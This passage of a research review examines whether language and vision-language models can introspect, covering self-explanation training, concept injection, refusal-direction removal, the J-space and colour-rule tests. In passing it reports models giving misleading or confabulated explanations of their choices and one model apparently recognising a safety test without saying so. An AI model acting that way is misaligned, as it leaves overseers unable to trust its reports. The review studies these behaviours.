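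The researchers then made 32 pairs of models, training both models in each pair on the same new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each newly trained part of the network contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean the patterns were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

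This suggests that accurate reports often draw on the same stored preferences as the choices do. But it does not fully answer the objection, because a stored fact about Macbeth could influence both the choice and the report. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the method cannot confirm that an individual model's reports draw on those preferences. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model that reports accurately but has a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right for some unrelated reason.

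### Learning about oneself from fewer examples

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared models with observers again, this time on questions about what happens inside a model. They obtained the correct answers from experiments and existing interpretability tools, then trained models to answer three questions:

- What kind of text produces a given pattern of activations? If the pattern appears with "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer is city names.
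- What happens if some activations come from a different sentence? With activations from "Rome is the capital of" in place of those from "Paris is the capital of", a model might answer "Italy" instead of "France".
- Would removing a hint from a multiple-choice question change the answer?

After training, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the full effect of swapping its own activations 64.0% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, was correct 54.1% of the time. For the effect of removing hints, Qwen was correct 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 5.0% on the first task and 8.9% on the second, so it needed training to do either well.

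Llama also needed less training data to explain itself than Qwen needed to explain Llama. With 0.8% of the data on activation patterns, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final score at describing its own patterns, depending on the measure. With the same share of the data, Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final score at describing Llama's patterns, and that final score was lower than Llama's. Needing less data is a practical advantage because correct descriptions take a lot of resources to produce.

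However, Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, described Llama-3.1-8B's activation patterns about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, scoring 77.0 out of 100 against 76.2. A Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters scored lower than both. The score seems to depend mainly on how closely the explainer's activations resemble the target's. The researchers also fed the activation patterns to the explainer, so it had to interpret them but not detect them. Even when Llama-3.1-8B explained itself, the explainer was a copy that was trained while the original stayed fixed.

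### Explaining ordinary mistakes

Studies from 2026 test self-explanation on more ordinary behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do in a similar case. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

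gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements did.

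That advantage is small but consistent. Yet 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

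Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts because it relied too much on the names of the program's two inputs, "max" and "min". When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

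Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models improved substantially. But when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, the observer predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. This differs from Li and colleagues' result with hints, and suggests that a model's advantage over an observer on planted cues may not carry over to everyday mistakes.

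An observer can predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how they would behave in new tests. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19 on average, while those of an outside model with the same record reached 0.28. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that models can have privileged access to their own workings for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

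### Asking about one failure

Suppose a driving model brakes too late for a cyclist, and an investigator asks it why. Relying on its answer would go beyond the evidence, because these experiments tested language models on written prompts. At best, a model trained to report its weights could describe what it generally relies on. If it reported giving great weight to whether an object was inside a lane marking, she could test that hypothesis on the recording. But with a correlation of 0.75 across hundreds of weights, any one reported weight could still be far off, and she could not tell from the report which ones were wrong.

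If she has the recording and the software, she can move the cyclist inside the lane marking and rerun the model. Binder et al. and Karvonen et al. both point out that running a model is a simpler way to learn what it would do than asking it. A complete investigation of a mistake in text with Karvonen et al.'s system costs about $1 to $2. Li et al. think that in high-stakes cases people must always check a model's self-explanations with more rigorous methods.

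A self-report would be more useful for questions that changing the input cannot settle, such as whether the model braked late because it was treating the drive as a test. But she could not easily check the answer, so she would have to judge it by the model's accuracy on questions people could check. If one in ten of its explanations had been badly misleading, she could not tell whether this one was too.

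A report of a standing preference would also be the same before and after the crash. To test whether a report depends on what happened inside a model on one occasion, researchers have to change the model's internal state on that occasion and see whether the report changes too, as they do in concept injection.

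## Can a model detect what is happening inside it?

*Concept injection* tests whether a language model can detect what is happening inside it. Researchers add the activation pattern of a known concept to the model, then ask whether it detects a change. They can check the answer because they created the state. A similar experiment could test whether a driver who says "I'm getting sleepy" is introspecting. Researchers would secretly give her a sedative before some drives and not others, then question her before her steering had time to change.

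Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised the method in 2025. The procedure in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* is mostly subtraction and addition, though Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares it to "targeted digital neurosurgery".

### Putting a concept into a model

To inject the concept "bread", the experimenter does the following:

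1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The difference is a list of numbers, or *direction*, that stands for what is particular to bread.
3. Start a new conversation and tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
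4. Add the direction to the activations at the same layer while the model reads the question and answers it.

The addition follows a short formula:

h′ = h + α × v

In this formula, h is the list of activations that the layer would normally pass on, v is the concept's direction, and α is the strength of the injection. This invented example has three activations, while a real model has thousands for each piece of text.

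| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "Tell me about bread" | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average after other words | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Direction for bread, v | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| While the model reads the question, h | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| The same with bread added at strength 2, h′ | 3.0 | −1.2 | 2.1 |

The prompt is the same with or without the injection, so another model could not tell from the prompt that anything had changed.

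Lindsey tried this with 50 randomly chosen words on a range of Claude models. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer that reported noticing a thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

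The other roughly 80% of trials failed in several ways. The models usually missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated the answer. One model with "dust" injected described a speck of dust as if it were visible. In a trial with "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. Shoppers in the stocking study similarly denied that a pair's place in the row had affected their choice.

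An injection might make a model more inclined to say yes. To check, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions the model normally answers with no, and it did not say yes more often. He also considered whether the model might claim to detect a thought just to bring up the concept. When told it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

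The model did much worse when nobody had told it about injections. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave answers that suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials. An investigator therefore could not rely on a model to report a problem on its own.

### Four conditions for introspective awareness

Lindsey set four conditions for saying that a model is aware of an internal state. The first is that the model's report of that state must be accurate. The second is *grounding*, which means that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a neural network meets the first condition but not the second, because it says so only as a result of training.

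The third condition, *internality*, rules out reports that a model could infer from its own output. The driver who judges her sleepiness by the white line does not meet this condition. Concept injection tests for grounding by changing the model's internal state. It tests for internality by requiring the model to report a thought before it has mentioned the concept.

The fourth condition is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about and adds a direction that pushes it to say "love". The model will probably write "I am thinking about love", but it may only have begun a standard answer and then produced the word it was pushed towards. Lindsey requires a *metacognitive representation*, an internal representation of the fact that the model is thinking about love, not just of love. His yes-or-no question gives indirect evidence of one, since a push towards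 the word "love" doesn't directly produce a "yes". He acknowledges that he did not demonstrate one directly.

Even a successful answer may contain made-up details. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense". The experiment can confirm that the model detected and named the concept, but not that it had any basis for this description.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick in which people justified choosing a face they had rejected. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, Claude tended to say the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on how well the word fitted the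 conversation. This is evidence of a kind of introspection, but it also shows that researchers can make a model say it intended a word it never chose.

### Evidence of a hidden ability

Training chat models to behave as assistants may also teach them to deny having thoughts. If so, a model could answer "no" because of this training, even when it contains information about the injection. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, using Gemma-3-27B, a model with published weights. They found a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, removed it, and repeated the injections.

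| Version of Gemma-3-27B | Detected an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Released assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before assistant training, the model answered yes equally often with and without an injection, so it was not detecting injections. After the training, its answers did depend on whether there was an injection, but it was also cautious about reporting one. Removing the refusal direction undid much of that caution and raised the share of injections that the assistant both detected and named from 4.6% to 24.1%.

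How much a 7.3% false alarm rate matters depends on how common injections are. If half of all conversations contained one, about 90% of the model's alarms would be correct, but if only 1 in 100 did, about 8% would be. Real internal faults are presumably rare, so a model with these rates would be a poor detector on its own.

Macar and colleagues also trained a single list of numbers to add to the model's activations. Adding it raised detection of concepts not used in the training by 75 percentage points, with no increase in false alarms. The numbers are the same in every trial, so they carry no information about whether a concept has been injected. This suggests that the model already contained that information but was not using it in its answers.

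The model's internal workings fit this explanation. Some features in later layers, which Macar and colleagues call *gates*, promote the answer "no" by default. Earlier features, which they call *evidence carriers*, respond to injections and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates.

The researchers also tested whether some concepts merely happen to push the model towards "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, subtracted one concept's direction from the other's, and injected the result and its exact opposite in separate trials. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, the two opposites could not both trigger it, but both did in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs.

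Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, became able to detect injections during assistant training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. It still lacked the ability after learning to imitate good answers, and gained it after learning from pairs of answers, one better than the other. Macar and colleagues found that the contrast within each pair was the main cause, and that pairs on almost any subject worked.

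In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) brought out a similar ability by changing only the prompt. Like the Alpamayo driving models, a language model stores activations for text it has processed. The researchers injected a concept into the stored activations for the first part of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked the model about it. The conversation's words were fixed in advance, so the model could not find the answer in them.

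Without further information, the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% otherwise. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, they found a much stronger signal than in the final answer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three.

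The prompt does not seem to work by teaching the model where to look. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was 70% with the document and a correct description of the experiment. It was 84% when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, and also 84% when the prompt combined meaningless filler text with a vague question. For a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

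Injection also changed the model's answers to some questions unrelated to introspection. It barely affected answers to easy factual questions. On questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it raised the probability of "yes" by as much as 25.8 percentage points, compared with a maximum of 39.1 points on the introspection question. Some of the apparent detection may therefore come from injection making "yes" more likely when the model is uncertain.

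### Apples

A model can detect that a concept has been injected into it without being able to identify the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of the injections in its coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Neither model falsely reported an injection, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

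Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Both models tended to guess common words for concrete, pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. A model that partly recognised the concept should have made related mistakes, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

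The researchers explain the correct answers without assuming that the model introspects. An injected concept makes a model more likely to talk about that concept, so if the injection continues while the model answers, it will sometimes lead the model to say the right word. Three results support this. Correct names appeared later in the answer than wrong ones, as if the injection needed time to take effect. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, its ability to name the concept fell sharply, while its ability to detect the injection fell much less. And when they made the model say the concept's name before asking the question, naming improved more than detection did.

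Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found contrary evidence. They stopped their injections before questioning Qwen, yet its activations still indicated which of nine concepts they had used. With the most favourable prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an earlier injection could make a concept more likely to come up without the model recognising it. This objection also applies to Claude. Lindsey requires the model to report detecting an injection before it names the concept. This protects the claim of detection from the objection, but the injection could still supply the name once the model has said yes.

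Lederman and Mahowald compare the models with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which people get a real signal but make up an account of its content. Like Pomerleau's confidence measure for ALVINN, such a model could show an investigator that something was unusual without identifying the cause.

Their controls also show that an injection can easily produce a false "yes". At one layer and strength where Qwen detected injections well, it also answered yes in 29% of coherent responses when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes 16.3% of the time. It answered yes more often about its own injected thoughts than in either control, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence that part of the effect is real. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

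### Is noticing an anomaly enough?

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests for privileged access, because the prompt contains no trace of the injection. They also require *second-order computation*, meaning that the report comes from a representation of the model's own state, a requirement much like Lindsey's fourth condition. They point out that a very simple rule could pass Lindsey's test without such a representation. The rule would print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations exceeded a threshold. Its reports would often be right, and the altered state would cause them, but the rule would not be introspective.

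In the original experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model strongly towards a concept and nobody altered the activations. Four open models often mistook the effects of these prompts for altered activations, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may have detected that their state was unusual without being able to tell why. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used.

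Singh and colleagues found a more basic fault in another kind of experiment. Researchers had computed labels from a model's activations as it read sentences, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the model, because the labels followed features of the sentences. Success therefore didn't require access to the activations, although it had seemed to. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label.

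Others doubt that a yes-or-no question reliably tests detection. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and found that the injections could bias the model towards "yes", making detection look better than it was. The online essay *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether the same bias appears on unrelated factual questions and argues that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

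One way to avoid this bias is to ask the model where an injection happened. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a text with ten marked positions and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the position's label or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first piece of the answer, so the model could not use anything it had already written.

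| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Said "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

A model choosing a position at random would be right 10% of the time. These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and they come from concepts that the researchers chose because the models located them well. The labels mattered a great deal, and when they were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in about 87% of the trials that had no injection.

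The study then traced the answers to particular *attention heads*, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in a text to another. Thirty-two *gate heads* in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, influence whether the model reports a change. One or two *router heads* in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the router outputs. When they reset the gates to their normal state, the model mostly stopped reporting a position, even though the router outputs still contained that information.

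These results explain how an internal change leads to a report, and they match the finding by both Macar and colleagues and Lederman and Mahowald that detection is separate from identification. They do not settle whether the process counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues say it does, because they accept Lindsey's conditions. Under these conditions, a model that notices an anomaly in its own activations is introspecting if its report depends on the anomaly, does not depend on the model's own output, and is more than a direct translation of the anomaly into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents the state as its own. They agree that studying mechanisms is the way to look for this evidence, and cite Macar and colleagues as a first step.

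In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to locate an injection. They injected directions into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. They then compared the classifier's answers with the model's own at different stages of training.

| OLMo 3 32B | Classifier | Model's own answer |
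|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model answered at the level of chance, although the information it needed was already in the network. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. A strong injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network because of how the network is built. A model can learn to report this trace without learning to examine its own reasoning. The injections were also four times the size of a typical activation pattern, and the model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of the first layer.

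The base model's 89.6% can be consistent with the finding that Gemma detected nothing before its assistant training, because the tasks differ. A model can choose among nine sentences just by comparing them, but to answer yes or no it also needs a threshold for how large a disturbance must be to count. Assistant training may contribute more to that threshold than to the underlying sensitivity.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research and reran the experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how much models' habit of denying that they have mental states affects the results. He calls the findings "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. He thinks these factors generally undermine the case for introspection but don't settle the question. The most plausible candidates for introspection are the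 leading companies' own models, whose internals outsiders cannot examine. Since open models can produce similar results for less interesting reasons, he thinks researchers with access to the closed models now have to show that theirs are different.

Despite their papers' titles, the two sides agree that injections affect what models say about themselves, sometimes before any visible clue appears, and that models' ability to report them is inconsistent and sensitive to wording. They disagree about whether a model that names the concept correctly has recognised it or was only pushed towards the word, and about whether a model must represent its state as its own. It is also unknown whether a model that can detect an artificial disturbance can detect anything about an ordinary decision. An investigator would care most about this last question, because a car's network makes its decisions without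 injected concepts.

### What a model is in a position to report

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic looked for the parts of a model's internal activity that it can put into words, whether or not anyone has injected anything into the model. Their paper, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these parts with what a person is aware of while reading. A reader's brain adjusts her posture and turns curves on the page into words without her noticing, but she can describe an image that comes into her head.

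Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found the reportable part with the Jacobian lens. Like the simplest heat maps, the lens relies on derivatives. It measures how a slight change in the activations at one layer would alter the activations at the last layer, where the model chooses its words, and averages the result over about a thousand texts:

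J = average of [∂(activations at the last layer) ÷ ∂(activations at this layer)]

The derivatives for a single text would show what the model is about to say in that text, while the average shows what a pattern tends to make the model say, now or later, across many situations. Combining J with the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the patterns that a few of these directions can form together.

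In Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most about 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at once. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

The researchers tested whether this small part controls what the model reports. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was prominent in the J-space. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

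The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so we should expect them to affect words. In a more informative test, Gurnee and colleagues built concept directions with the method Lindsey had used and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the concept's variation. After scaling both parts to the same size, they used each part to try to change the item Claude named. The J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. When they also prevented the remainder from re-entering the J-space at later layers, its effect fell to zero.

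The researchers got a similar result with injected thoughts. They began Claude's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, then checked which word it was most likely to name. Without an injection, that word was "elephant". "Elephant" was already prominent in the J-space while Claude read the question, which suggests it was not an arbitrary guess like Qwen's "apple". When the researchers injected the J-space directions for other words only while Claude read the question, Claude named the injected word in most trials. Injecting "lightning" did not make it mention lightning elsewhere in its answer.

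This is evidence that this model, at least, can do more than guess at an injected thought's content. It may also help explain why so many earlier injections went unnamed, since by these figures more than 90% of an ordinary concept direction has almost no effect on reports. But the model did not have to decide whether an injection had occurred, so the result does not show whether it can detect one.

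Claude can also hold things in the J-space it doesn't write down. When asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it did so, and "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers. A question about such a step could have an accurate answer. In safety tests, words such as "fake" sometimes appeared when a model had apparently recognised it was being tested but not said so.

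Other things influence a model's output without entering the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. It did appear when they asked what part of speech the next word would be. Claude had used the grammatical category both times, but only the second question put the category's name into a form Claude could report.

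An explanation requested after a decision may therefore draw on a representation that the question created. When Claude gave an adjective, the category influenced its choice but was not available for it to report. If someone then asked about the category, Claude could work it out from the passage and answer correctly, but so could any observer who knew grammar. The same may be true of the sum 36 + 59, which Claude computed by an unusual method but explained with the schoolbook one. The study did not test that example, but the unusual method may have run outside the J-space, while the schoolbook method was easy to put into words.

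The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the *global workspace* they study in people. In global workspace theory, the brain's specialised processes work mostly outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues stress that the resemblance is partial. A language model has no separate processors competing for entry as the theory describes, and information passes forward through its layers without the brain's feedback loops. They take no position on whether a model has experiences.

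The boundary of the J-space is also approximate. The basic lens finds only concepts that match a single piece of text in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss an idea that takes several words to express. Training may move the boundary too. That would fit with what Atkinson and colleagues suspect, that models report their preferences better once training has moved those preferences into earlier layers.

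If the finding holds more widely, even an honest model will be unable to report some causes of its decisions directly. It could name such a cause only by inferring it as an outsider would, even if the cause was strong and present throughout the decision. Low-level visual processing is a likely example, as it is in people, but these experiments concerned text, and researchers have only begun to try concept injection with images. A driving model that steered by the grass might be able to report the grass, perhaps as one of many things in view, without being able to report that it was steering by it.

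## Do models that see and speak know what they saw?

When a vision-language model outputs "I saw a cyclist", that answer may come from the picture, the wording of the question, or a learned expectation that cyclists appear beside cycle lanes. Studies from 2026 tested whether such models follow the rules they state, whether they can distinguish what an image shows from what researchers have inserted into their activations, and whether they can identify the kinds of scene they process poorly.

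### When is an apple red?

To check a driving model's stated rule, such as that it brakes for any object at least halfway into its lane, an investigator would have to show it objects in many positions and watch when it brakes. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, ran a similar check with colour. They took line drawings of 220 objects and 25 plain shapes and varied how much of each was coloured in, from none to all. They gave some objects their usual colour and others an unlikely one, such as blue for a strawberry.

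The researchers asked five models what colour the object in the image was. They also asked each model for a rule stating how much of an object must be a certain colour for the object to count as that colour. A model follows its rule if it names the colour whenever the coloured share reaches the threshold it gave, and otherwise answers "white". Any threshold is acceptable, so a model can be wrong only by contradicting itself.

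Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the five. The table shows how it handled an apple that was 10% red, depending on when it stated its rule.

| When it stated the rule | Threshold | Its estimate of the red | Answer | Rule followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same reply as the colour | 30% | – | Red | No |
| Looking at the picture, before naming the colour | 30% | 15–25% | Red | No |
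| After naming the colour | 75% | 10–15% | White | Yes |
| Before seeing the picture | 65% | 30–40% | White | Yes |

In the second row, the model described the apple as "predominantly white", put the red below its own threshold, and then called the apple red. In the third row, it had already answered "white", and any threshold above 15% would have been consistent with that answer. It chose 75% and called this the industry standard, which looks like confabulation.

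GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases when a familiar object had its usual colour. That figure seems to describe the partly coloured drawings on which the model did worst, since all the models followed their rules far more often when a drawing was blank or fully coloured. The models erred towards naming an object's usual colour. All five did so for most objects once a fifth of the drawing had that colour, and four of them named a colour for 15% to 25% of objects that had none. They never did this with blank shapes.

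Drawings of objects contain more lines than drawings of shapes, which might have confused the models. Even after allowing for this, Nemitz and colleagues found that the models followed their rules less often for objects in their usual colours than for shapes. The gap was 5 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and 24 to 33 for the other models. Recognising an apple seems to make a model more likely to answer "red". In the same way, a model driving a car could state a sensible rule for stopping and then break it because a junction looks familiar.

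When the models could see the picture, the thresholds they gave also rose with the amount of colour in it. Qwen3.5-9B's threshold rose from about 30% for an uncoloured object to over 60% for a fully coloured one. This trend disappeared when the models gave their rule before seeing any picture. An investigator who shows a model the crash scene before asking for its rule may therefore get an answer influenced by the scene.

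### Did people follow their own rules?

Nemitz and colleagues gave the same task to 173 people in Britain and the United States. Each person judged 90 drawings and, either before or after, set a threshold on a slider.

| When people set the threshold | Average stated threshold | Coverage at which they switched to the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drawings | 60% | 33% |
| After the drawings | 52% | 26% |

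People's stated thresholds were about twice their actual ones. On drawings that were about half coloured, they obeyed their stated rules only about 30% of the time, below GPT-5-mini's lowest rate of roughly 40%. Yet the paper concludes that people follow their rules and models do not. It argues that people overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. On this account, someone who says an apple must be 60% red and calls it red at 33% is obeying her rule, because 33% looks like 60% to her.

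The evidence supports only part of this defence. Nemitz and colleagues cite research that puts the overestimate at 10% to 20%, but the gap they need to explain is 26 or 27 percentage points. They also cite *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size* (Warden, Witt and colleagues, 2025), but its participants looked at nine circles and judged how much they differed in shade or size, not how much of anything was coloured.

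Radiologists are a closer comparison because they estimate what share of a lung is diseased. In *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, Bercean, Birhala and colleagues (2023) showed 40 radiologists lung images with the affected part already marked in red. The average error was about 1 percentage point on nine easy images and about 10 on nine designed to mislead. In reports on 109 real patients, radiologists overestimated by about 16 points, which is still well below 26.

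Ordinary people may also err in both directions. In *Numerosity Comparison, Estimation and Proportion Estimation Abilities May Predict Numeracy*, most of the 238 participants overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones. This pulls estimates towards the middle, so it could make 33% look like 40%, but probably not 60%.

Nemitz and colleagues could have tested the defence directly by asking people how much of each drawing was coloured, but they asked only the models. GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6 estimated the coverage accurately, so misjudging it cannot excuse them. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen overestimated it, so they deserve some of the allowance that the researchers make for people. The researchers also report that people were consistent more than 80% of the time when judged by the thresholds people actually used. But they derived those thresholds from the same answers,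 so the result shows that people judged steadily without showing that they knew their rule.

Two results do favour the people. Those who set a threshold first chose a higher one and also demanded more colour before they switched, which suggests that stating a rule affected their judgments. People's errors also hardly depended on what the drawing showed. Their thresholds were about twice as high as they should have been, so halving them would be roughly right on average for an apple or a pentagon, but no single correction would work for the models.

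### Seen or imagined?

*Reality monitoring* is psychologists' term for the ability to tell what we perceive from what we imagine, and people sometimes fail at it. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) asked volunteers to imagine tilted stripes while watching flickering noise. On the last trial, the researchers secretly faded in real stripes that were barely visible. When the real stripes had the same tilt as the imagined ones, 41% of people judged that something real had appeared, compared with 25% when the two were at right angles. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain mixes perceived and imagined signals and treats the mixture as real if it is strong enough.

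*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, November 2026) used concept injection to test six VLMs for the same ability. The researchers showed each model a picture or a plain grey square, and told it that they might inject a thought separate from the image. The model had to name the main object it saw, say whether there was an injected thought, and name it. If the picture shows a laptop and the injected thought is "airplane", the right answers are "laptop", "yes" and "airplane".

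With the grey square, Gemma-3-27B detected and named the injected thought, without claiming to see it, for 35% of 150 concepts. It reported a thought in 3 of 972 trials without an injection. To check whether the injection was merely pushing the model towards a word, the researchers repeated the injections but asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma then produced the concept 3% of the time.

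The table gives results for all six models with the grey square. It counts only exact matches to the injected word, which lowers Gemma's 35% to 31%.

| Model | Reported a thought | Named it correctly as a thought | Produced it as the first word to come to mind | Said it was in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
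| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | Ignored the instruction | 48.7% |

Only Gemma named injected concepts more often when asked about its thoughts than when asked for any word. Qwen3-VL-8B detected more injections but could rarely name them, much like the language models that kept guessing "apple". Gemma's result is the best evidence so far against the idea that an injection only makes a word more likely, but the comparison is imperfect because a model may have a strong default answer when asked for any word and a weaker one when asked about a hidden thought.

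A grey square is also the easiest case because it contains no objects, while a car's camera always has something in view. When the picture contained an unrelated object, Gemma reported only 15% of the injections and correctly named 3%. With real photographs, its naming rate fell from 42% to 2%.

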